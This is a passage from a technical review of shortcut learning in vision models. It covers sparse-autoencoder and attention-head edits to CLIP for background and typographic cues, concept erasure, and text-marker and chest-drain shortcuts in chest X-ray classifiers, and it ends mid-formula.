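Joseph and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they switched off random features, which had almost no effect. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 77.22% and 78.89% on CelebA and between 22.12% and 22.59% on Waterbirds. In the second, they applied the same selection rule to the network's own neurons. This raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy to at most 78.89% under the strict criterion and 80.56% under the relaxed one, well below the 86.67% achieved with dictionary features. On Waterbirds, the neuron edit left both accuracies unchanged to two decimal places at all twelve layers. A substantial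 ablation would normally change at least a few answers, so the threshold search probably removed few neurons or none.

The controls support the modest claim that features chosen for blond hair have more effect than random features or single neurons. Joseph and colleagues did not try projecting out a difference of means, so the controls do not show that a dictionary is necessary.

### Why the background barely moved

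Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background is easiest to separate in early layers, before the network has mixed it with other information, and that a localized cue such as blond hair is easier to separate in later layers. Their relaxed results are broadly consistent with this. On Waterbirds, the best scores came from layers 3, 5 and 6, and no dictionary exceeded 25% from layer 8 onward. On CelebA, the best scores came from layers 8 and 9. This helps explain which layer works best, but not why more than 60% of the worst group was still misclassified at even the best layer.

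One possible reason is the selection rule. Joseph and colleagues define the Waterbirds cue as the water background, so the rule picks features that are more active on water. But the worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land. Water features are weak in those images, so switching them off changes little, while the land features that push the answer towards "landbird" stay on. Joseph and colleagues may have applied the rule in both directions, since the features they illustrate include land as well as water. CelebA doesn't have this problem, because the cue is blond hair and the group it harms, presumably blond men, has blond hair.

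The rule can also select waterbird features, because bird type and background are correlated in the training images. Removing these features lowers accuracy, so a strict criterion will reject the whole selected set, including the real background features. This would explain why the gain on Waterbirds was small under the strict criterion and much larger under the relaxed one.

A background is also harder to describe than a hair colour. Yalavarthi and colleagues point out that land and water scenes vary widely, and that a dictionary may need more features for "land background" than for something specific like a patch of colour. An edit that misses some of these features leaves part of the cue in place. Keeping the reconstruction error can also preserve part of the cue. The top-K dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues explained between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the layer, and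 the unexplained variance may well contain information about the scene.

### Editing the final embedding

Other researchers have edited only CLIP's final image embedding. Zhao and colleagues did so without a sparse autoencoder. They collected the embeddings of a dataset in a matrix, found the 50 directions that account for most of its variation, and rotated these directions to make each image's description sparse. If *a<sub>iℓ</sub>* is the strength of concept *ℓ* in image *i*, the rotation (called Varimax) maximizes

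Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> [ mean over *i* of *a<sub>iℓ</sub>*⁴ − (mean over *i* of *a<sub>iℓ</sub>*²)² ]

The term in brackets is the variance of the squared strengths. It is large when a concept is strong in a few images and close to zero in the others, which is the same kind of sparsity that an SAE is trained to produce. But the dictionary has only 50 entries, all at right angles, so switching one off is the same as projecting out its direction.

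To find the background concepts, Zhao and colleagues wrote descriptions of the form "a certain bird with a certain background" and matched them to the concepts. A concept counted as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. Removing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave 39.0% in the worst group, so nearly all of the 22.6-point gain came from the removal. On CelebA, where eyeglasses were the suspected shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and rebuilding alone gave 74.9%. This model may not have relied much on eyeglasses to predict hair colour.

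Yalavarthi and colleagues call their method DIAL. It uses an SAE trained on the final embeddings of a general collection of captioned images. It needs no labelled images, although the user must name the cue, for example "male" and "female". CLIP itself sorts the images into those with and without the cue, and each feature then receives a score:

score of *j* = (mean of *f<sub>j</sub>* with the cue − mean of *f<sub>j</sub>* without) × cos(*d<sub>j</sub>*, *t*<sub>cue</sub>)

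The first factor is the difference in means that Joseph and colleagues used. The second measures how closely the feature's direction matches CLIP's text embedding of the cue. A waterbird feature may be more active on images with water, but its direction should match the text embedding of a water background less closely, so multiplying the two factors lowers the score of features that merely occur alongside the cue.

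DIAL selects the features that make up a chosen share of the total score and projects out the space they span, partly or completely. It does this only for images that lie far from the centre of their predicted class or that received a different prediction from similar images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.37% to 52.82% with ViT-B/32 and from 31.93% to 68.69% with the larger ViT-L/14. On CelebA, it rose from 78.89% to 83.47% with ViT-B/32 and from 73.35% to 85.24% with ViT-L/14.

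A variant called DIAL+ does not need the name of the cue. It switches off each feature in turn and selects those that most often change the predicted class in suspicious images. On ViT-L/14 this worked as well as naming the background, with 69.18% accuracy in the worst group, but on ViT-B/32 it barely improved accuracy on the same images (42.26%).

Yalavarthi and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the selected features from ViT-L/14 embeddings, and projection worked much better than setting the features to zero. With a perfect dictionary, zeroing should work better, because projection also removes part of any useful signal that lies along the same direction. They attribute the result to the selection missing some features of the cue. Zeroing leaves those features untouched, while projection removes any part of them that lies in the space spanned by the selected features. This suggests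 that the dictionary had split the background over more features than the scoring could find.

### Whether the results can be ranked

At first sight, the gains on Waterbirds suggest a ranking.

| Study | Encoder | Where it edits | Average / worst group before | Average / worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, relaxed | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Layer 5 | 68.8% / 22.4% | 70.1% / 36.6% |
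| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Final embedding | 68.5% / 41.4% | 71.9% / 52.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Final embedding | 84.8% / 38.1% | 89.6% / 60.7% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Final embedding | 83.7% / 31.9% | 82.6% / 68.7% |

The first three rows use the same encoder design, but worst-group accuracy before editing ranges from 22.4% to 41.4%. This 19-point spread is larger than the gain in either of the first two rows. Joseph and colleagues' best edited model still has lower worst-group accuracy than the unedited models in the other two studies.

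Differences in the prompts, the trained weights or the images could cause this. The wording of the text prompts sets the boundary between the classes, so a different prompt can correct the classification of many waterbirds without changing how the encoder represents their backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues used the bare prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird". The weights may differ because several trained sets exist for the ViT-B/32 design. The images may differ too. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the standard training set, where most birds have their usual background. If they measured accuracy on those images, the usual backgrounds alone would make their average look high.

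Each study's before-and-after comparison is therefore sound evidence about its own model, but the table does not show which method is best. The results are consistent with editing the final embedding, which all remaining background information must pass through, being more effective than editing a single middle layer. Confirming this would require testing both methods on the same weights, prompts and images.

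Two further studies do not fit into the table. In one, Kim and colleagues switched off features such as graffiti in a vision transformer trained on class labels, not CLIP, and their score for telling the object from the cue has no fixed relation to worst-group accuracy. They picked each feature by hand from the analysis of a single image, and switching it off also helped on other images of the class, so one example can be enough to find a shortcut feature.

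*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary to control fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning improves CLIP on the new task but often makes it less accurate on unusual images. The researchers therefore added two penalties to the training loss, one for changes to the embedding that the dictionary cannot express and one for activating features that were inactive in the original model. Average accuracy was 64.6% across three ImageNet variants with unusual images, such as sketches, and a newly collected test set, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising the squared change in the embedding, without a dictionary, gave 64.5%.

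Morelli and colleagues did not test Waterbirds or CelebA, and their penalty probably would not remove an existing shortcut. It discourages new features but not the strengthening of existing ones, so fine-tuning can still strengthen a grass feature that is already active in pictures of cows. They also found that after ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the dictionary's original features were still in use, and the dictionary described the embeddings worse than their average would. A list of shortcut features compiled for one version of an encoder may therefore be useless for the next.

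### Simpler rivals

Yalavarthi and colleagues also compared DIAL with Ideal Words and TIE. Ideal Words changes only the text embeddings. It combines each class name with different backgrounds and averages the resulting embeddings so that the background cancels out. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 60.28% with ViT-B/32, ahead of DIAL's 52.82%, and 64.17% with ViT-L/14, behind DIAL's 68.69%. TIE shifts each image embedding along a direction computed from text prompts about the background. With a background label for every image, it reached 71.35% with ViT-B/32 and 78.82% with ViT-L/14, the best result for each encoder. On CelebA, DIAL did slightly better than either method.

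Another simple option is last-layer retraining, in which a developer freezes the encoder and fits a new linear classifier to its output, using images in which the cue and the label are balanced. This can work because an encoder that relies on the background for one task usually represents the bird as well, so the classifier only has to weight the two differently. On balanced images, any weight on the background reduces accuracy, so training pushes that weight towards zero, although the encoder's output may still contain the cue in full.

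The method and the procedure of Joseph and colleagues both require images labelled for class and cue. Someone who has those labels could instead fit a new last layer, which needs no dictionary but serves only one task. An edit to the encoder could in principle help every classifier built on it, including a zero-shot classifier for unlabelled classes.

A third option is to remove whole attention heads. Apart from normalisation, the final CLS token is a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLP steps, so a researcher can compute how strongly each head's contribution moves the class score when the background changes. The contributions that move it most can then be replaced with their averages over many images. A Base-size encoder has only 144 heads to search, compared with 49,152 features. Removing heads is less precise, however, because a head that carries information about scenery may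 also carry information about the bird. Joseph and colleagues compared their features with individual neurons but not with whole heads, so their results leave open whether the finer units were worth the effort.

### When every bird has the expected background

Last-layer retraining needs counterexamples. Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds whose training set has none, with all 2,066 birds on the background that matches their class. The test set contains 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The encoder was a small DINOv2 model with a 384-dimensional CLS token, and each result is an average over three training runs.

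Fel and colleagues supplied the missing information through a background direction. They took 64 birds, placed each on water and on land, and averaged the differences between the two activations:

*δ* = mean of (*z*<sub>water</sub> − *z*<sub>land</sub>), *v* = *δ*/‖*δ*‖

The calculation requires pairs of pictures that differ only in their backgrounds, but no class labels. Training then penalised any dependence of the output on *v*.

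The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7% when applied to the last layer's output, and to between 85.9% and 93.8% when applied at layer 9. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, because it would get every mismatched bird wrong, so even the model with ordinary training must have learned something about birds. Heat maps of the regions that supported the answer "waterbird" spread over the scenery after ordinary training, but concentrated on the bird after training with one of the penalties.

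These scores are much higher than those of any of the CLIP edits, but the comparison is unfair because Fel and colleagues trained a classifier for this one task and could adjust the entire network. The other methods repaired a zero-shot classifier without training it. Fel and colleagues also had pairs of images with the same bird, which are easy to produce when the images are collages but very hard to obtain for real photographs.

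The most informative result about the value of dictionaries comes from Fel and colleagues' test with a frozen encoder, in which they trained only the classifier on top. Erasing the background direction worked about as well as the penalties, and both came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, which is last-layer retraining under ideal conditions. On this benchmark, when a cue is known and its direction can be measured cleanly, erasing that one direction is enough, and a dictionary adds little except help in discovering the cue.

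### Why the difference of means beat the probe

Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the direction used in the penalty. On frozen features, with the same form and strength of penalty, the difference of means gave about 90%, while the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images gave about 80%. The gap appeared with both linear and nonlinear classifiers. When Fel and colleagues tilted the direction away from the difference of means by random amounts, accuracy fell as the angle grew.

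As in the chest-drain example, the direction that best detects the cue is not the one in which the cue moves the activation, because a good probe avoids numbers that vary for other reasons. For two groups with the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear probe has the direction

*w*<sub>probe</sub> = Σ⁻¹*δ*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. It coincides with *δ* only in special cases, for example when the spread is the same in all directions.

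Suppose that changing the background from land to water moves the activation by *δ* = (1, 1). Differences between birds spread the activations with a variance of 4 along the first number and 1 along the second. The probe then has the direction (0.25, 1), because the second number is the more reliable guide to the background. A classifier that reads along (1, −0.25) is completely insensitive to the probe's direction, since 1 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 1 = 0, and so it satisfies the penalty perfectly. But when the background changes, its score still changes by

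(1, −0.25) · (1, 1) = 0.75

Penalizing *δ* itself produces a classifier that scores along a direction such as (1, −1), and its score does not change. The probe's failure is awkward because the probe gives the background least weight in the first number, which varies most between birds and is therefore useful for classifying them.

Switching off a dictionary feature subtracts its decoder direction from the encoder's activations, but SAE training doesn't guarantee that this direction matches how the activations would shift if the background really changed. Pairs of images that differ only in background would be a good way to check.

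### Whether an erased background is gone

Fel and colleagues also tried to erase the background at layer 9 with LEACE while the whole network continued to train. LEACE makes the mean activations for water and land equal, so no linear probe can do better than guessing on the images used to compute the correction. Linear probes then scored close to chance at that layer, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background almost perfectly, and linear probes could identify it again two layers later.

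Equal means do not imply equal distributions, and a small example shows how much can remain. Suppose that two numbers in the activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for images with water, equally often, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for images with land. Both means are (0, 0). Any linear score is as likely to be higher for a random land image as for a random water image, so linear probes fail. Yet the two numbers always have the same sign on water and opposite signs on land. The next layer can detect this with two ReLU units:

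ReLU(*z*₁ + *z*₂) + ReLU(−*z*₁ − *z*₂)

The sum is 2 for every water image and 0 for every land image, so the background is now a single number that any linear classifier can use. Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2. At layer 9, the activations for water and land had equal means but spread out in different directions around them.

How thorough an edit must be therefore depends on where it is made. A CLIP zero-shot classifier is linear, so a nonlinear trace left after a cue is removed from the final embedding can do little harm. The middle layers that Joseph and colleagues edited lack this protection, because every later layer can recombine what is left. The risk is probably greater in Fel and colleagues' experiment than in a frozen encoder, because their network could adapt to the erasure during training. In both cases, researchers can check for remaining traces with little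 work by switching the features off and then fitting new linear and nonlinear probes at that layer and the ones that follow. If the probes can still predict the background, only images with mismatched birds and backgrounds can show whether the classifier still uses it. Systems like LLaVA would need this check even after an edit to the encoder's last layer, because the language model that receives the encoder's patch activations is itself a deep nonlinear network.

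## Written text in the image, from mislabelled objects to hospital markers

Written text is an easier cue to study than a background. It covers only a few patches, software can detect it, and researchers can add a word to any picture or remove it. They can therefore easily measure how much the text affects a model's answer before looking for the features or attention heads responsible.

### A word that overrides the object

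If someone writes "Goose" across a picture of a cat, CLIP will often classify the picture as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, Goh and colleagues first described the effect after attaching handwritten labels to objects. The study also cites the SCAM benchmark, on which such attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

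The likely cause is CLIP's training. Internet captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so reading the text helps match images to captions. In zero-shot classification, the printed word "goose" then moves the image embedding towards the text embedding of "goose", whatever animal the picture shows.

Most of the studies below use the same three test sets: RTA-100 (1,000 images), PAINT (110) and Disentangling (about 180). Many of the images show everyday objects with a misleading word on a sticky note, and the correct answer is always the object.

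### Switching off text features

Joseph and colleagues applied their difference-in-means rule to the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, comparing ImageNet pictures with copies that had a wrong word written on them. Because every object appears equally often with and without text, the rule is much less likely to mislabel an object feature as a text feature. On Waterbirds, by contrast, it could mislabel a waterbird feature as a water feature.

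They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so this step mostly adds related features. It helps when a dictionary has split a cue over several features, as apparently happened with the bird backgrounds. The final set contained 495 of 49,152 features, and switching them off lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

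Joseph and colleagues compared this edit with a learned prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023). The prefix is one token added before the class name in the text prompt. Training adjusts only this token, and an additional loss keeps the class names close to their original meanings. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4% without that loss, but only to 60.9% with it.

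| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Learned prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 495 features switched off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The feature edit works, particularly on Disentangling, where it corrected about 45 more images than it caused the model to get wrong. But on its own it beat the prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or about one image. The two defences are easy to combine because the feature edit changes the image encoder and the prefix changes only the text prompt. The combination beat the better single defence on Disentangling and matched it on the other two sets.

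The edit may come too late in the network. By CLIP's last layer, the word "tiger" may already activate the same features as a picture of a tiger, and switching off the features that respond to writing would not undo that. An earlier edit could stop the word from reaching the CLS token.

### Removing the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where this transfer happens. They trained probes on the CLS token at every layer to identify either the object or the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word with more than 99% accuracy in every CLIP model tested.

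To find the attention heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

text score of a head = attention from CLS to text patches ÷ attention from CLS to all patches

The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. In the Base-size model, this removed 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points to 68.3% on RTA-100, by 14.6 points to 72.7% on PAINT and by 31.1 points to 85.0% on Disentangling.

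A high text score does not prove that a head passes on the word. The output of a head is a weighted sum, *o* = Σ *A<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, where *A<sub>j</sub>* is the attention to token *j* and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the vector that the head takes from that token. If *v<sub>j</sub>* contains nothing about the word, the head can attend to the text without transmitting it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore used a measure that includes both factors. For a direction *u*, they calculated how the head's output along *u* would change if token *j* received a slightly higher attention score before normalisation:

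*A<sub>j</sub>* (*v<sub>j</sub>* · *u* − *o* · *u*)

The result is positive only for a token that receives attention and contains more of *u* than the head's weighted average. They computed this value for many random directions and selected the heads in which an unusually large share of the positive values fell on text. In those heads, they made the CLS token attend only to itself. Finding the heads took 1,280 images and less than a minute per model.

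A few months later, the same researchers replaced the random directions with a learned dictionary. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE encoder for each head, so that every feature belonged to one head. They scored each feature by the same text attribution as before and by its clarity, which is the average similarity between the images that activate it most. Measuring clarity requires no added text. Features for writing tend to have low clarity because the images that activate them have little in common except text.

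The table gives average accuracy in percent for five sizes of CLIP. The two papers report slightly different figures for the undefended models.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | ImageNet-100 without added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 54.8–55.1 | 45.6–51.3 | 81.5 |
| Learned prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Heads chosen by attention (Hufe and colleagues) | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 81.0 |
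| Heads chosen with random directions | 71.7 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Heads chosen with a dictionary, text attribution | 70.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Heads chosen with a dictionary, clarity | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |

Choosing heads with a dictionary was no better overall than choosing them with random directions. In the dictionary study, the researchers also suppressed each head separately and compared the actual gain with the rankings. For ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.57 for text attribution with the dictionary, 0.65 for a gradient measure without any dictionary and 0.71 for clarity. The dictionary therefore contributes little to finding the heads when a researcher knows the cue and can add it to images. Its advantage is that clarity can find them without examples of the cue.

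Clarity is less reliable when the same few words recur across images. When the researchers added words from a set of only five to the images used for scoring, the correlation between clarity and the actual gain fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. CLIP places images with the same word close together, so a text feature appears to have a coherent subject. This matters for X-ray archives, where the same few letters recur on images that already look alike. Comparing the images with DINOv2, which was trained without text, solved the problem for photographs, but X-rays might still look too similar for this to work.

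### What disappears with the text

These defences remove some of a model's ability to read along with the shortcut. After Hufe and colleagues removed the text heads, accuracy at recognising printed words fell by 8 to 30 points. In the Base-size model, it dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% on the easier version of the test. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the edited models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested an alternative that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong. This reduced the average loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points but weakened the defence on most attacked datasets.

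Blurring the writing before an image reaches CLIP is much simpler than removing heads, and it worked better. Hufe and colleagues used text-detection software to find the writing. On ImageNet pictures with a wrong word added, blurring raised the Base-size model's accuracy from 46.9% to 68.5%, compared with 66.8% after removing heads. Blurring was more accurate at all five model sizes, by up to 10.8 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points. It adds a processing step for every image, but when software can locate the cue, any edit to the encoder should have to outperform blurring.

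The head defences also lose most of their effect in systems that generate text. Hufe and colleagues changed only what the heads write to the CLS token, whereas LLaVA-style systems pass patch activations to the language model. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads for all tokens in several such systems and tested them on questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.4% to 46.1% in Gemma3-4B, but only from 53.07% to 53.08% in InternVL3.5-14B. The gains for CLIP classifiers usually exceeded ten points. Text may reach the language model through other heads, or the language model may recover the word from what remains in the patches.

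Misleading text can also affect medical versions of CLIP. Hufe and colleagues added false diagnostic labels to photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, the labels reduced a specialised model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing text heads brought it back to 81.4% and slightly raised accuracy on the unaltered photographs, to 84.4%. The researchers added these labels to mislead the model, but hospital images also contain writing that is there for other reasons.

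### Text markers in COVID-19 X-rays

Radiographers usually mark one side of a chest X-ray with a letter such as "R", and the equipment may add the hospital's name or recording details. These marks can indicate where and how the image was taken. If most images of sick patients come from one source and most images of healthy patients from another, the marks also predict the diagnosis.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published classifiers that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined whether such classifiers recognised the disease. They built a model representative of dozens of published ones, created hundreds of variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. Performance dropped on images from new sources, which suggested the models had learned differences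 between the datasets.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team then identified the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most affect a model's output, sometimes marked the lungs and sometimes marked text, arrows or the corners of the image. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images typically fooled the classifiers, so the classifiers were using features that the networks had changed. The researchers also swapped the text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on the text.

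The swap is the strongest evidence about text because it changes the cue, keeps the lungs the same and measures the model's output. A saliency map alone would leave more doubt. Model architecture made little difference, but better data had a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues recommended that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, which would make hospital markings less informative about the diagnosis.

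A marker can also be linked to the disease in more than one way. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 prototype that relied heavily on an "R" in the upper left of the image. The researchers suggest that newer machines, or hospitals in badly affected regions, may add the letter more often. They also note that COVID-19 patients often lie face down, which makes it practical to place the marker on the detector. The letter could therefore reflect how severe cases are treated as well as which hospital took the image. Blurring it would not remove other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning alongside text as a common shortcut, and Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, add image contrast and sharpness.

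### A head that attends to the corner

DeGrave and colleagues showed that classifiers can rely on text, but did not identify which internal components do so. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for such components in a Base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They ran it on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and examined where each of its 144 heads directed the CLS token's attention.

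On the first X-ray they examined, head 10 in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch containing an annotation in the top left corner. The highest value for any other head was 12.4%. For each of 200 X-rays, they then divided the head's average attention to nine patches in that corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. They classed an image as affected if this ratio exceeded 2, which it did in 123 images (62%). The average ratio was 57.5 in the affected images and 0.77 in the others.

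The size of that ratio is somewhat misleading. In affected images, each corner patch received 0.0164 of the head's attention on average, about three times the 0.0051 it would get if attention were spread evenly. Ratios rise far above 3 because the centre received almost no attention. The researchers also used this ratio to define the groups, so the groups cannot overlap in it.

To test whether the annotation caused the pattern, Muhumuza and Kalenzi used inpainting, which fills a region with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the centre rose by an average factor of 1.52 in affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). The content of the corner therefore drives the head's attention. It is less certain that the head responds to the text itself, because affected images also had higher local contrast in the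 corner, and the researchers did not replace the text with a letter-free patch of equal contrast.

Experiments on CLIP are one reason to want that control. Liu, Ye and colleagues found almost the same text heads when they used scrambled letter shapes as when they used real words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border worked moderately well, which suggests that some apparent text heads in this smaller model respond to borders in general. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's model is the same size but was trained differently, so this possible explanation still needs to be tested there.

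Two other vision transformers had similar heads, with 80% and 88% of images affected, and the original head behaved the same way on 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection. Fine-tuning the whole network on 200 X-rays raised the share of affected images from 61.5% to 62.5%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but the increase was only two images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

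### Attention without reliance

To test whether the head affects diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a classifier that chooses between four abnormal findings and "no finding". The classifier was trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Its answer changed for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three heads, it changed for 9.8% and 11.7%, so in neither test were changes more common among affected images. In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, switching off the head changed the answer for only one of the 200 images.

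Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret this as redundancy, with the text signal spread over so many components that removing three makes no visible difference. They argue that the signal cannot be weak, because inpainting had shown that the annotation drives the head. But they reported only how inpainting affected attention, not how it changed the diagnosis, so the classifiers may not have relied on the text at all.

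Several details favour this simpler reading. The experiment does not show that corner text predicted the diagnosis in the classifiers' training data, and they would have learned the shortcut only if it did. The researchers located the head in the ImageNet model and did not report checking that the corresponding heads in the two classifiers still attended to corners. They chose the other two heads because their attention was concentrated, not because it fell on text. The head's survival through fine-tuning is also consistent with this reading, since training tends to change a head little when it hardly affects the output.

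An attention head can attend strongly to text in an image even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on that text, just as an encoder can represent a background that the classifier ignores. The information the head takes from the text patch may lie in a direction that has no effect on the diagnosis. An attention map would then show a bright spot on the text, but removing the text could change the diagnosis only through whatever the head attended to instead.

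The effect of text may still be spread redundantly across many heads. Suppose text raises the score for pneumonia by 1.0 through ten heads that contribute 0.1 each. Switching off one head would lower the score by 0.1, and switching off three would lower it by 0.3, which might change few diagnoses. With groups of 123 and 77 images, the experiment could also have missed a difference of about six percentage points in the single-head test. But the effect of text is not this redundant in all vision transformers. In CLIP, removing 8 of 144 heads corrected a large share of the errors that text had caused.

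The two readings make different predictions about the diagnosis when the text itself disappears. For each X-ray *x*, let *x*⁻ be the same image with the text inpainted, and let *s* be the classifier's score for a disease. The effect of the text is

*Δ* = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*⁻)

If the classifier does not use the text, *Δ* should be close to zero. If it relies on text through many components, *Δ* should stay clearly different from zero after the three heads are turned off. If *Δ* instead shrinks towards zero, those heads carry the shortcut. The average absolute value of *Δ* matters more than its signed average, because text could raise the score in some images and lower it in others.

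Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the inpainted images, so a first version of this test would only require running them through the classifiers. Inpainting a text-free area of the same size would show how much of the change in output comes from the editing. Swapping text between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would avoid blank corners that the classifier may never have seen. The test also needs a classifier trained on data where the text does predict the diagnosis, since a test that found no reliance on text there would be too insensitive to trust elsewhere.

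If the text changes the diagnosis but removing individual heads does not help, an SAE dictionary becomes more useful. An SAE trained on the activations after a layer receives the summed output of all the heads up to that point, so a single text feature could capture a signal that arrives through many heads. Switching that feature off and measuring *Δ* again would show how much of the dependence on the text it accounts for.

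## Chest drains in the detection of collapsed lungs

Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, the same condition that the classifier should detect. This makes the drain harder to separate from the diagnosis than the letters in the corner of an X-ray, which have nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. On an X-ray, radiologists look for the thin line of the lung's edge and, beyond it, a region without the usual lung markings. Both signs can be faint, particularly when the patient is lying down. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air escape. The tube usually appears as a conspicuous line across the image.

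Doctors insert the drain after they have found the pneumothorax, so it marks patients who are already receiving treatment. A classifier that relies on drains can do well on hospital archives and still miss patients with a dangerous pneumothorax that nobody has noticed. It can also raise false alarms, because a drain may stay in place after the lung has expanded again.

### Cases with and without drains

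Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) documented this shortcut in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no drain. The radiologist then labelled drains in the test set's pneumothorax cases. The team measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

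The team also tried to find the problem automatically by clustering the pneumothorax cases according to the network's activations. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of the cases had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. A person would still have had to notice this difference by inspecting the clusters. The method also did not separate the known subgroups in a dataset of bone X-rays.

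Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues confirmed the gap on CheXpert. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience labelled the drains independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the images they could not settle. The researchers trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on equal numbers of pneumothorax cases and other images. The other images never had drains. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. On images from NIH-CXR14, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. More training data improved every score but did little to narrow the gap, which on CheXpert fell from 10 points with 4,000 images to 8 points with 24,000.

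Differences in pneumothorax size do not seem to explain these gaps. If cases with drains tended to have a larger pneumothorax, even a classifier that ignored drains would find them more easily. For *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at one hospital and recorded the size of each pneumothorax. About 40% of the one-sided cases measured less than 1 cm, both with and without drains, and 28% of those with drains measured more than 2 cm, compared with 32% of those without. An algorithm trained on public data still had an AUC of 0.77 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without.

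The cohort also shows how far the shortcut alone can go. Of the one-sided cases, 74.9% had a drain, as did 12.7% of the patients without a pneumothorax. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUC equals

(1 + share of cases flagged − share of controls flagged) ÷ 2

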